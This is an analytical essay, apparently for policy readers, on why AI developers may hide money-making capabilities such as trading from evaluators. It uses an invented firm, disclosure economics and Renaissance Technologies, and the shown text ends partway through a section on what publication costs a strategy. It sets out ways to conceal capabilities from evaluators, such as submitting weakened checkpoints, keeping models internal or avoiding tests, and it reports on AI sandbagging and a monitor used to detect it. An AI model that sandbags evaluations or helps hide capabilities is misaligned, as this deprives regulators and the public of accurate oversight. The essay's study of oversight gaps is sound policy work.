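# Incentives to hide money-making AI capabilities from evaluators and regulators

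## What it means to hide a capability that makes money

AI developers usually advertise what their models can do, because they make money by selling access and customers will not pay for an ability they have never heard of. This publicity also gives outside testers and regulators much of what they need to judge whether a model is dangerous. The incentive to advertise weakens when a developer can make money by using a model itself. The developer may then do better by keeping the ability secret, and testers may underestimate its models as a result.

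Corvane, an invented developer, sells an AI assistant to businesses. In March its researchers finish a larger model, try it on market data and find that it picks short-term trades in commodity futures well enough to make money after costs. Corvane gives the model $50 million of company funds to trade with, and by September the account has grown by a third. In October, before launching a modest upgrade of its assistant, the company invites an outside evaluator to test whether the upgrade can hack computers or help someone build a biological weapon. The evaluator works for two weeks and writes an accurate report, but most likely learns nothing about the trading model. Nobody at Corvane lied, but the evaluator had no reason to ask about trading, and Corvane never offered the trading model for testing.

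### Abilities that pay without customers

A directly monetizable capability is something a model can do that earns its holder money without the holder selling access to the model, such as Corvane's trading. By contrast, a model that teaches French superbly is worth little to its developer until somebody pays for lessons, so the developer has to advertise it. Many capabilities fall in between. A developer can sell a model's programming skill by subscription, or it can use the model in place of engineers it would otherwise hire, but that saving turns into profit only through some other product that the developer still has to sell.

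Trading, hacking and persuasion are the usual examples because they can be turned into money in few steps. A trader needs capital and a brokerage account, and the counterparty does not ask whether a person or an AI chose the trade. A skilled hacker can find and sell zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them). Persuasion raises any income that already depends on changing minds, such as advertising or fundraising, but it is the weakest example because the persuader still needs something to sell.

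Evaluators do not look for all of these capabilities equally. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives hacking, bioweapons design and human manipulation as examples of the dangerous activities that developers' safety plans try to measure. Trading is not among the examples, which is reasonable because evaluators look for ways a model could do great harm, and making a profit on futures is not obviously one of them.

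### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Barnett and Thiergart describe four steps. First, the evaluators work out how the model could cause harm. Then they design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, such as breaking into a practice network, and try to get the model to do them. Finally, if the model can do them, the developer should hold back the release or pause training until it has dealt with the risk.

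The procedure depends mostly on its third step. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test, and evaluators can get it wrong, for instance by leaving out tools or extra training that would have made the model better. The procedure nonetheless treats failure to elicit an ability as a sign that the model lacks it.

Developers test their own models and publish results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time. That comparison is sensible for customers, but a developer's most capable generally available model is not necessarily the most capable one it has.

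Outside testers come from nonprofits and governments. One of the most active is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen pieces of past work up to September 2026 and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. METR takes no payment for the work but depends on companies for early access.

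Government evaluators also depend on others for access to models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The institute could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Politics can also limit access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, and it dropped that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The US government's own tests are voluntary and measure hacking ability. When the administration settled their details in August, an official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or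 how it would report results, according to Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Five weeks later the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).

Outside testers usually get a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model at some stage of its development, which they query over an internet connection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that this is the typical arrangement and that testers see little of the systems a developer runs internally. Developers decide whether to grant access at all, and they have rarely done so more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier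 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers usually have days rather than weeks to work. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements that miclchen assembled with an AI model's help and only spot-checked, lists three working days for the British institute with Claude Opus 4.6 and three weeks for METR with GPT-5. The European Union's code of practice for such models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

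Because evaluators have so little time and such limited access, they take many of a developer's claims on trust. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, included a table of assurances from the company. OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true for its assessment. It had introduced this checklist a few months earlier with GPT-5. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR said OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading, which is a sound inference as long as the developer gains nothing from a low score.

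Evaluators depend more on the developer when their own measurements are poor. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and above 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR changed no conclusions at the company's request, but it warned readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight.

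### Four ways to leave the estimate too low

Concealment means leaving an evaluator or regulator with too low an estimate of what a developer's models can do. Because the definition depends on the estimate, a developer can conceal an ability without lying, and perhaps without much planning. Motive matters for blame, but outsiders can seldom determine it. Corvane could conceal an ability in four ways.

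A developer can decline to test an ability, which leaves it with no result to hand over. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that it was unclear whether companies assess the models they use internally as they assess the ones they release, and they suspected that staff learn what internal models can do largely by using them. Use is an unusually good substitute for testing when an ability makes money. Corvane's directors can judge the model's skill from the trading account every evening without a formal evaluation. Most gaps in testing have more ordinary causes. METR, for example, left persuasion out of its November 2025 assessment because it was concentrating on the dangers of AI that speeds up AI research and AI that sustains itself outside human control.

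Corvane can also test the model and not report what it finds. Suppose its researchers run the model against two years of price data, write up a spectacular result and file it away. Honest answers to a checklist like METR's might never reveal that result. OpenAI gave an assurance that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, which were about software work, and a trading record wouldn't contradict those. The developer keeps the secret only because the question was narrow, which makes this route easy to take and hard to punish.

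A bolder company would submit a weaker version. Corvane could remove the trading model's price feeds and submit a checkpoint from before its extra training on market data. The evaluator would then see a general model with modest ability in finance. Something close to this may already happen without any intent to deceive. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, remarked that companies sometimes have versions specialised for one domain and do not seem to test them. More crudely, a company could train the model to fail at chosen tasks. The assurance about suppressed capabilities would rule this out if anyone could check it.

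It is difficult to tell whether a developer has deliberately weakened a model or made an ordinary mistake. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI supplied one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, then confirmed on 11 November that the later one was final. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again. OpenAI volunteered this warning, and METR might have had no way to notice the problem without it.

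The simplest way to hide a money-making capability is never to release the model that has it. Pre-deployment evaluations happen because a launch is planned, so a model with no planned launch doesn't get one. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems run. Some laws now cover internal use, and some developers have voluntarily opened internal models to evaluators. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that METR examined developers' best internal models for a risk report in early 2026, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. But the minimum programme the researchers recommend for evaluators with such access covers the monitoring, permissions and alignment of internal AI, and their appendix lists measuring the models' capabilities as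 a possible extension.

A model can also underperform for its own reasons, which researchers call sandbagging. It recognises a test and does worse than it could, perhaps because a high score would bring restrictions. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish sandbagging from ordinary weak elicitation. It should also be distinguished from concealment by a developer, because a sandbagging model misleads its developer along with everyone else, and the developer has every reason to help detect it. METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that showed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, using an automated monitor on some and human readers on others. The monitor flagged seven runs, which METR read and judged to be false alarms. A search of that kind would find nothing at Corvane, because its model tries its best at every task the evaluator sets and it is the staff who hold the missing information.

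### Models that stay inside

An unreleased model is not usually a warning sign in itself, because nearly every major model goes through a stage of internal use. Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside its own business, whether or not it ever releases the model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, uses OpenAI as its main example. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, after extensive internal testing. By then it had built another model that could reach a gold-medal score on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months.

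Acharya and Delaney did not object to the delay itself, and thought it good that developers spend those months on safety testing and refinement. They also pointed to a commercial reason for holding back, which is that a company may not want to give rivals a tool that speeds up its own research. Google's engineers, for instance, had a coding assistant, trained on company data, that nobody outside Google could use. Whether developers will go further and hoard their best models is a separate question. Acharya and Delaney worried that the public, policymakers and auditors could not see the dangers of internal models, and they proposed that the American government extend its voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development.

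Gaps of this size existed before 2025. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. They also report that the company held back its speech generator, Voice Engine, for more than a year, and they commend its caution in doing so. Evaluators allow for such gaps. When METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, it moved its starting point back by 60 days in case the company had been using similarly capable models internally before the launch. METR chose that figure before OpenAI had told it anything about such use.

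A developer can keep a model internal without hiding what it can do. OpenAI itself had announced the mathematics result, so anyone who followed the field knew roughly what the unreleased model could do, although nobody outside could use it. Corvane could likewise trade with its model for years without hiding anything, as long as it told an evaluator or regulator, even in confidence, what the model does. A released model can also have a hidden capability. If Corvane sold the same model to the public but kept quiet about the data and training that turn it into a trader, millions of people would be using the model while only Corvane knew about its most profitable ability.

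## When silence pays more than advertising

A capability that makes money directly may be worth more to a developer if it stays secret. The standard economic argument about disclosure assumes instead that good news is worth more in public. It predicts that firms with good news will publish it, and that firms with bad news will then have to publish theirs too. If this held for AI developers, Corvane could not profit from silence for long, because outsiders would notice the missing information and correctly infer why it was missing.

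### Why sellers usually speak

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and buyers cannot see inside. The seller can say as little as it likes but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, because with seven the seller could have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the exact number.

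The same thing happens with five kinds of seller, whose products have quality 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. All five are equally likely, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so the sellers at 75 and 100 would gain by proving their quality. The average among the silent sellers would then fall to 25, so the seller at 50 would disclose too. That would lower the average to 12.5, and the seller at 25 would also disclose. Only the worst seller would have no reason to. Economists call this unraveling. When buyers can check claims and disclosure is free, all but the worst sellers disclose, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

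Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for any interested party that chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. The decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything. This result requires that communication costs nothing and that the decision-maker can detect when something is missing. Under Grossman's assumptions, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

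The theory fits ordinary sales of access to AI models fairly well. Customers can try a model themselves, publishing a benchmark score costs little, and programmers would be suspicious of a company that released a model without coding results.

### A secret that disclosure would destroy

Suppose the seller at 100 knows something that will earn it 120 as long as nobody else learns of it, and proving its quality would reveal the secret. It gets 100 if it discloses and 120 plus whatever buyers pay a silent seller if it doesn't, so silence is better even if buyers pay nothing.

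The best seller's silence also helps the weak sellers. The seller at 25 no longer wants to disclose, because the three silent sellers' qualities (0, 25 and 100) average 41.7, and buyers will pay that much for an unknown product. The sellers at 50 and 75 still disclose. No seller gains by switching, so the unraveling stops there. Because one of the three silent sellers is now the best in the market, buyers can no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness.

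The secret could be worth much less than 120 and still have this effect. If buyers expect strong sellers to keep quiet, they pay 41.7 for a silent product, and silence is the better choice for a strong seller whose secret is worth more than 58.3. If buyers expect everyone to disclose, they pay nothing for a silent product, and silence is better only if the secret is worth more than 100. When the secret is worth between 58.3 and 100, either pattern can last. Strong firms that habitually publish may therefore keep doing so only because buyers expect it, and the habit may be hard to restore once it lapses.

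Corvane can withhold information more easily than the seller in the example. It can advertise its assistant's writing and programming without mentioning trading, and customers will not think less of the assistant. Milgrom's decision-maker could detect that something was missing, but Corvane's customers have no reason to suspect an omission, because nobody expects a company that sells office software to publish a trading record.

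### Other reasons to keep quiet

Disclosure can be costly even for a firm whose secret is worth less than Corvane's. A proprietary cost is what a firm loses when rivals learn from its disclosure. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Robert Verrecchia's 1983 result for a cost that is the same whatever a firm's quality. The higher the cost, the higher a firm's quality must be before it discloses. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and disclosure costs 20. Firms above 40 disclose. A firm at exactly 40 is indifferent, because disclosing would leave it with 20 and silence would leave it valued at 20, the average quality of the firms below it. If the cost rises to 30, only firms above 60 disclose.

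Silence is still a bad sign in that version, because every firm faces the same cost and the strong ones can best afford it. In the five-seller example, only the best seller faces the cost, so the result is different. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, studied a related case in which firms with more private information also face higher disclosure costs. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, also doubt that every firm faces the same cost, since it depends on things outsiders cannot see, such as how easily rivals could copy a firm's technology. They treat the cost as a random amount that only the firm knows. When they fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that the cost was high on average and varied widely. They also showed that a positive cost does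 not guarantee silence. If disasters are common enough, investors think so badly of silent firms that even firms with bad news bear the cost of disclosing it. Earnings forecasts are very different from AI capabilities, but the result is a reason not to assume that every developer with something to lose by disclosing a capability will hide it.

A proprietary cost can also shrink over time. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu suggests that this might explain why some companies report late. Corvane, for example, could publish a paper on its trading model once three rivals had built their own.

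Some firms withhold information that rivals could not use. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asked why managers withhold things like earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One answer, which Bertomeu and colleagues trace to Dye, is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report. Suppose that half the sellers at each of the five quality levels have no evidence to show. Buyers then pay about 39 for a silent product, so a seller who knows that its quality is 0 or 25 gains by staying silent. An evaluator would have similar trouble interpreting Corvane's silence, because most AI companies have never measured how well their models trade.

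A developer that wants to sell information instead of hiding it faces a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. If Corvane tried to license its trading method to a bank, it would have to reveal enough to convince the bank's analysts, who might then build something similar. Letting customers use a model without showing them how it works partly solves this problem. But customers would still learn that the method works, and if they all traded on the same predictions, they would compete away the profit.

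A law that requires developers to disclose whatever they find can discourage them from looking. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can decide whether to test their products. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller has to test and publish to dispel that suspicion. When sellers must disclose their results and obey the rule, buyers can believe that a silent seller has none, so a seller who fears a bad result can skip the test. Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that when information costs money to acquire, people acquire less of it if they know they must share it. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads firms to search for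 less information.

A firm that skips testing normally gives up some useful knowledge, but Corvane could still see from its trading account how well its model trades. Managers often learn about their firms in the course of ordinary business. Dye (1986) observed in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that they acquire private information by reading and drafting budgets. If the law covered only the results of formal evaluations, Corvane could stop evaluating its model's trading ability and keep trading, leaving the regulator with less information than before while losing little itself.

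### What a secret is worth

How much a developer gains from silence depends on how long the secret lasts. Suppose that it earns π a year until a rival discovers it or somebody leaks it. Let h be the yearly rate at which such losses occur, and let r be the discount rate, which measures how much less the developer values money that arrives later. The chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−ht), and a dollar that arrives after t years is worth e^(−rt) today. Adding up the expected profits over all future years gives the value of the secret:

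V = π / (r + h)

The secret lasts 1/h years on average. If only a rival's progress can end it, 1/h is the developer's average lead time, which is how long it has a capability before a rival matches it.

Suppose Corvane expands its trading until it makes $2 billion a year, and r is 0.1. If h is also 0.1, the secret lasts ten years on average and is worth $10 billion. If h is 4, it lasts three months on average and is worth about $0.49 billion, roughly a quarter of one year's profit. The formula assumes that profit stays level and then stops abruptly. Trading profits more often shrink gradually as competitors arrive, so the formula probably overstates the value of a secret that others are close to finding.

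Corvane should compare this value with the extra income it would earn by advertising the ability and selling access to it. It will sell its assistant either way, so the assistant's existing revenue does not count. Suppose customers who want trading advice would add $200 million a year to profit. Lead time affects the choice because customers often stay with a supplier after rivals catch up, whereas the trading income ends when a rival arrives. If both incomes ended then, Corvane would prefer $2 billion a year to $200 million whatever the lead time. If Corvane instead loses the extra subscription income at a rate of only 0.1 a year, that income is worth $1 billion. Silence then pays ten times as much as advertising when the secret lasts ten years, and about half as much when it lasts three months. The two are equal at an average lead time of a little over six months.

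The formula can also estimate how much a developer loses by telling only a regulator. Suppose that a confidential report adds 0.1 to the yearly rate of loss because officials might leak it. A secret that would have lasted ten years falls in value from $10 billion to $6.7 billion, while one that would have lasted three months loses only about $12 million. Developers with the most durable secrets therefore lose the most from the risk of a leak, and may not accept a promise of confidentiality that satisfies most of the industry.

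### When a safety warning helps a rival

A developer may also have to choose between protecting a secret and warning people about a danger. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses a laboratory that has found something dangerous in its model. A public warning would help defenders, for instance by letting software companies know what to patch. But a rival could also infer from it that the laboratory has made progress, even if the warning contains nothing about the laboratory's research.

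Only Laboratory A knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage and whether its evaluation has produced verifiable evidence of danger, which is more common in advanced projects. If A has such evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. Laboratory B sees only whether A publishes a warning, and then either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up.

A's benefit from warning includes any outside reward and a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. Reporting also takes work, such as validating the evidence and removing sensitive details. If B speeds up, A also suffers a competitive loss, which is larger if A is advanced because it has a lead to protect. B gains more from speeding up if A is advanced, because B can still contest the market. B must weigh that gain against the usual downsides of hurrying and, once a warning has confirmed the danger, an additional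 risk of causing an accident.

After a warning, speeding up is worthwhile for B only if the probability that A is advanced is at least a certain level, called the pursuit threshold. In Ding's worked example, B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if it is not. Speeding up costs 3, and the confirmed danger adds another 3, so B must be at least 60% sure that A is advanced for the expected gain to cover the total cost of 6. In general, the threshold is (total cost − gain if A is not advanced) ÷ (gain if A is advanced − gain if A is not advanced).

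In the example, 70% of the laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced. The benefit of warning is 4, and the reporting cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. If B reacts to a warning by speeding up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other loses 1. If B never reacts, every laboratory with a reporting cost below 4 publishes. Advanced laboratories then send 70% of the warnings, so B would do better to speed up. If B always reacts, advanced laboratories publish only if their cost is below 1, while the others publish if theirs is below 3. Advanced laboratories then send only 44% of the warnings, so B would do better to keep to its schedule.

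Neither pattern can last, and the model reaches equilibrium when B speeds up after 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories then publish 18% of their dangerous findings, and the others publish 28%. B is exactly 60% sure that a laboratory that warns is advanced, so it is indifferent between speeding up and not. Given the same evidence of danger, a laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 would publish if it were behind and stay silent if it were ahead.

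Paying laboratories to warn leads to the disclosure of more findings, including more from advanced laboratories, but B speeds up more often in response. The table gives results for different outside rewards, using Ding's parameters. Without any warnings, the probability of an accident would be 3.6%.

| Outside reward | Advanced laboratories that report a danger | Other laboratories that report a danger | Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
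|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 (the case above) | 18.2% | 28.3% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel | 31.3% | 32.6% | 8% | −0.159 |

A modest reward makes accidents less likely, but a large one makes them more likely than if nobody could warn. The harm would be hard to spot because B's belief about who sends warnings stays at exactly 60% over the first three rows. An official who checked the quality of the warnings and the mix of laboratories sending them would see only that the number of warnings had risen. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in Ding's model, because a laboratory that bears part of the loss from an accident warns only if the better defences outweigh the added danger from B.

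A confidential channel is a way to report to a regulator or auditor without telling the public or rivals. Ding's version sends the finding straight to defenders. It reaches fewer of them than a public warning would, but earns the same outside reward. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose the channel, and B speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. If B reacted more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence, and B would have no reason to speed up in response to laboratories that still warned publicly. With the reward held at 3.25, risk falls more than six times as much as it did with public warnings alone.

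These results depend mainly on the assumption that advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, and they also require that the rival can still catch up. If B could not close A's lead, news of A's progress would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to announce their progress. Ding shows that the reporting costs need not be evenly spread. B's belief stays exactly constant only because there is a single rival with a single threshold. If rivals' costs differ, larger rewards raise that belief slightly. The figures for the confidential channel assume that it never leaks.

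There is little evidence that laboratories behave this way. Ding notes that OpenAI began targeting the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is good evidence that laboratories try to catch up with one another, but the rumours concerned progress itself. Anthropic's warning in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview is a closer match, though it included some benchmark results, and Ding concedes that one cannot tell from public records whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule.

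In one respect, a public warning is riskier for Corvane than for Laboratory A. Laboratory A loses its lead only if B reacts, and B sometimes holds back because it knows that advanced laboratories tend to stay silent. But any trading firm that read Corvane's announcement might imitate it, and one good imitator would be enough to spoil the profit. A confidential channel should therefore appeal even more to Corvane, provided it trusts the people who receive the information.

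### Pretending to be weak

When outsiders test a silent developer's models, they can prove that a model has an ability much more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds this asymmetry into a theory of how to manage AI systems whose abilities and aims are unknown. A system can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond it. A passed test therefore establishes a minimum for what the system can do, but not a maximum.

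Bergemann and colleagues use the idea to work out when sandbagging benefits an AI system. Their designer evaluates the system and then sets a ceiling on its actions, such as a spending limit. The system observes what the situation calls for but may be biased towards going further than the designer wants. On their scale, the best ceiling is 1 minus the bias, unless the system's own abilities limit it to less than that. In one of their examples, bias rises with capability. A system with capability 0.8 has a bias of 0.22 and should get a ceiling of 0.78, while a system with capability 1 has a bias of 0.3 and should get 0.7. The stronger system can therefore get the higher ceiling by scoring like the weaker one. When bias always rises with capability, the designer's best option is to set the same ceiling for every system, so the evaluation makes no difference. When bias falls with capability,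 stronger systems get higher ceilings by showing what they can do, and the designer does as well as if it had known their abilities from the start.

Their agent is an AI system, but the same asymmetry applies to a firm, which can submit a weaker trading model than its best but not a stronger one. A firm could inflate a model's score, for instance by training it on the test answers or having staff help it, but it has little reason to when it gains by looking weak. The lesson about ceilings also applies, because if regulators impose heavier duties on developers whose models score higher, a developer has a reason to score low even without any trading profit. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to ongoing dealings, in which an agent's behaviour today can affect what the designer lets it do later. A developer has the same worry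 if it expects that admitting to an ability once will bring years of closer supervision.

Other parts of the theory do not transfer. Bergemann and colleagues let the designer choose an AI system's rewards and forbid actions, whereas a regulator cannot set Corvane's profits and may have no say over how the company uses a model internally. The agent in their theory also knows its own abilities, while a developer may not know what an untested model can do. But a firm can hide a capability more easily than a sandbagging model can, because it only has to choose which model to send for evaluation.

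The asymmetry also explains why a regulator cannot interpret silence as Grossman's buyers do. They assume that a silent seller has a poor product, and any seller with a better one can prove them wrong by showing it. A safety regulator worries that a silent developer has a very capable model. An ordinary developer would have to prove that it has no such model, and poor test scores do not prove that. A regulator who assumed the worst of every silent developer would have to treat a start-up with one mediocre chatbot the same way as Corvane.

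## Renaissance Technologies and the secret trading edge

Corvane is invented, but Renaissance Technologies is a real firm that has made money from secret trading methods for more than thirty years. James Simons, a mathematician and former code breaker, founded it in 1982. It trades by computer on patterns in market prices, and its best-known fund is Medallion. Outsiders have long known that Medallion has an edge, meaning that it can earn more than the market return for the same risk, but they still know little about how it does this.

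### The Medallion fund

Most of the publicly available figures on Renaissance's Medallion fund come from Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a book about Jim Simons whose appendix reconstructs the fund's record from 1988 to 2018. *How Jim Simons Built the Best Hedge Fund Ever*, a review of the book, reports that Medallion returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.1% after them. Those fees eventually reached 5% of the money invested plus 44% of the profit, according to a review from the CFA Institute. The fund never had a losing year before fees and had only one after them, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success*.

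These percentages can mislead. CXO Advisory, summarising an analysis by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, puts the compound growth rate before fees at 63.3%, enough to turn $100 into $398.7 million. At that rate, $1 million would have become almost $4 trillion, more than any fund has ever held. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, argue that compounding the yearly returns is a mistake. They are right, because investors could not leave their profits in the fund to grow. The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry* put Medallion's trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, but the fund managed only about $15 billion in 2021, according to Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay*, so most of the profit must have been paid out. The dollar total, which averages a little over $3 billion a year, is therefore a better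 guide to what the secret was worth.

Medallion earned this money from a very small advantage on each trade. CXO Advisory reports that the fund was right on only 50.75% of its trades. If every trade won or lost the same amount, that would mean a profit of 1.5% of the amount at stake. But Medallion made more than 100,000 trades a day, according to Senate testimony published by the Tax Policy Center. In 100,000 such trades, wins would outnumber losses by 1,500 on average, and if the trades were independent, luck would typically shift that number by only about 300. Real trades vary in size and often win or lose together, so the fund's actual results were surely less smooth. Even so, a small advantage repeated over that many trades can produce steady profits. Renaissance had to protect this advantage because a rival that made each trade slightly more expensive could have wiped out the profit.

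### Two firms and one mispricing

An edge is usually worth more to one firm than to several, because traders who exploit a wrong price also correct it. Suppose that a share costs $100 this morning and will be worth $101 this evening, and only one firm knows. Every 1,000 shares bought today raise the price by one cent, so buying 100,000 closes the gap. For simplicity, all buyers pay the price reached after today's last purchase. The firm earns the most by buying 50,000 shares at $100.50 each, which makes it 50 cents a share, or $25,000.

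If a second firm makes the same discovery, the two could each buy 25,000 shares and earn $12,500 apiece. But if one kept to 25,000, the other could buy 37,500 and earn about $14,060, so neither can rely on the other's restraint. They settle at about 33,300 shares each, where neither gains by changing its order, and each earns about $11,100. The competitor costs the original firm 56% of its profit, and the two firms together earn less than the first earned alone.

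| Firms that know | Shares each firm buys | Profit per share | Profit per firm | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 cents | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | 33,333 | 33 cents | $11,111 | $22,222 |
| 5 | 16,667 | 17 cents | $2,778 | $13,889 |
| 10 | 9,091 | 9 cents | $826 | $8,264 |

The firms in this example act at the same moment. If one is faster, it can take most of the profit before the other acts, so a trader may keep an edge that others know about as long as the trader stays faster than they are.

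### Capacity

Even a firm with no competitors can profitably put only a limited amount of money into a trading strategy. This limit, called capacity, is the amount the strategy can handle before the firm's own trades use up the profit. In the example, a lone firm that buys 25,000 shares spends about $2.5 million and earns $18,750. If it buys 75,000 shares, it spends about $7.6 million and earns the same $18,750, because its own orders have pushed up the price. If it buys 100,000 shares, it earns nothing.

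Renaissance responded by limiting Medallion's size. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* reports that Zuckerman counts "a willingness to cap the fund" among the reasons for its returns. The cap also explains why the fund is closed to outsiders. Fox Business reports that Medallion takes money only from employees and selected friends and relatives. Once insiders can fill the fund themselves, outside money adds little profit and mostly displaces theirs.

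Renaissance accepts outside money in other, larger funds, and Simons agreed that they had done less well. According to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), two of them returned 21.5% and 10.7% after fees in 2016, compared with 25% for Medallion in a relatively slow year. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports that Cornell described the outside funds' returns as "relatively mundane". This fits the idea that Medallion's methods cannot absorb much more money, but the outside funds also trade differently, so size may not explain the whole difference.

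Limited capacity makes secrecy easier, because a fund that already has all the money its strategy can use never needs to convince outsiders that the strategy works. Secrecy can make the income last longer, but it cannot raise the limit on how much money the strategy can use.

### Contracts and a lawsuit

The staff who developed a trading secret are the people most able to spread it. Renaissance binds its employees to secrecy by contract, according to PWL Capital's *Renaissance Technologies Medallion Fund* (2020). Letting them invest in Medallion probably also discourages leaks, since an employee with savings in the fund would lose money if its methods got out.

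Despite these protections, two employees left and, according to Renaissance, took its methods with them. Renaissance sued in a New York state court, alleging that they had used its secret algorithms to build an automated share-trading system for a rival hedge fund, Millennium Partners. In 2007 Millennium paid $20 million and fired both men, according to *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), by Renaissance's law firm, Cravath. The two men reached a confidential settlement with Renaissance a year later. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the allegation was true.

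The payment was less than 1% of what Medallion earned in an average year. It may not reflect what the algorithms were worth, because both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. To prove that someone stole a secret, a company may have to describe it in detail to a court and its opponent's experts. Getting the two men out of Millennium may have mattered more to Renaissance than the money. Jane Street, another trading firm, sued Millennium over departed traders in 2024.

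### What publication costs a strategy

Finance professors regularly publish trading ideas, so researchers can measure what happens when an idea stops being secret. A typical paper reports a predictor, which is a company trait that has been associated with unusually high or low share returns. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2013) tracked how 82 predictors performed after the period originally studied, both before and after publication. If a predictor weakens before publication, the original result was probably partly luck, and if it weakens further afterward, investors may have started trading on it.

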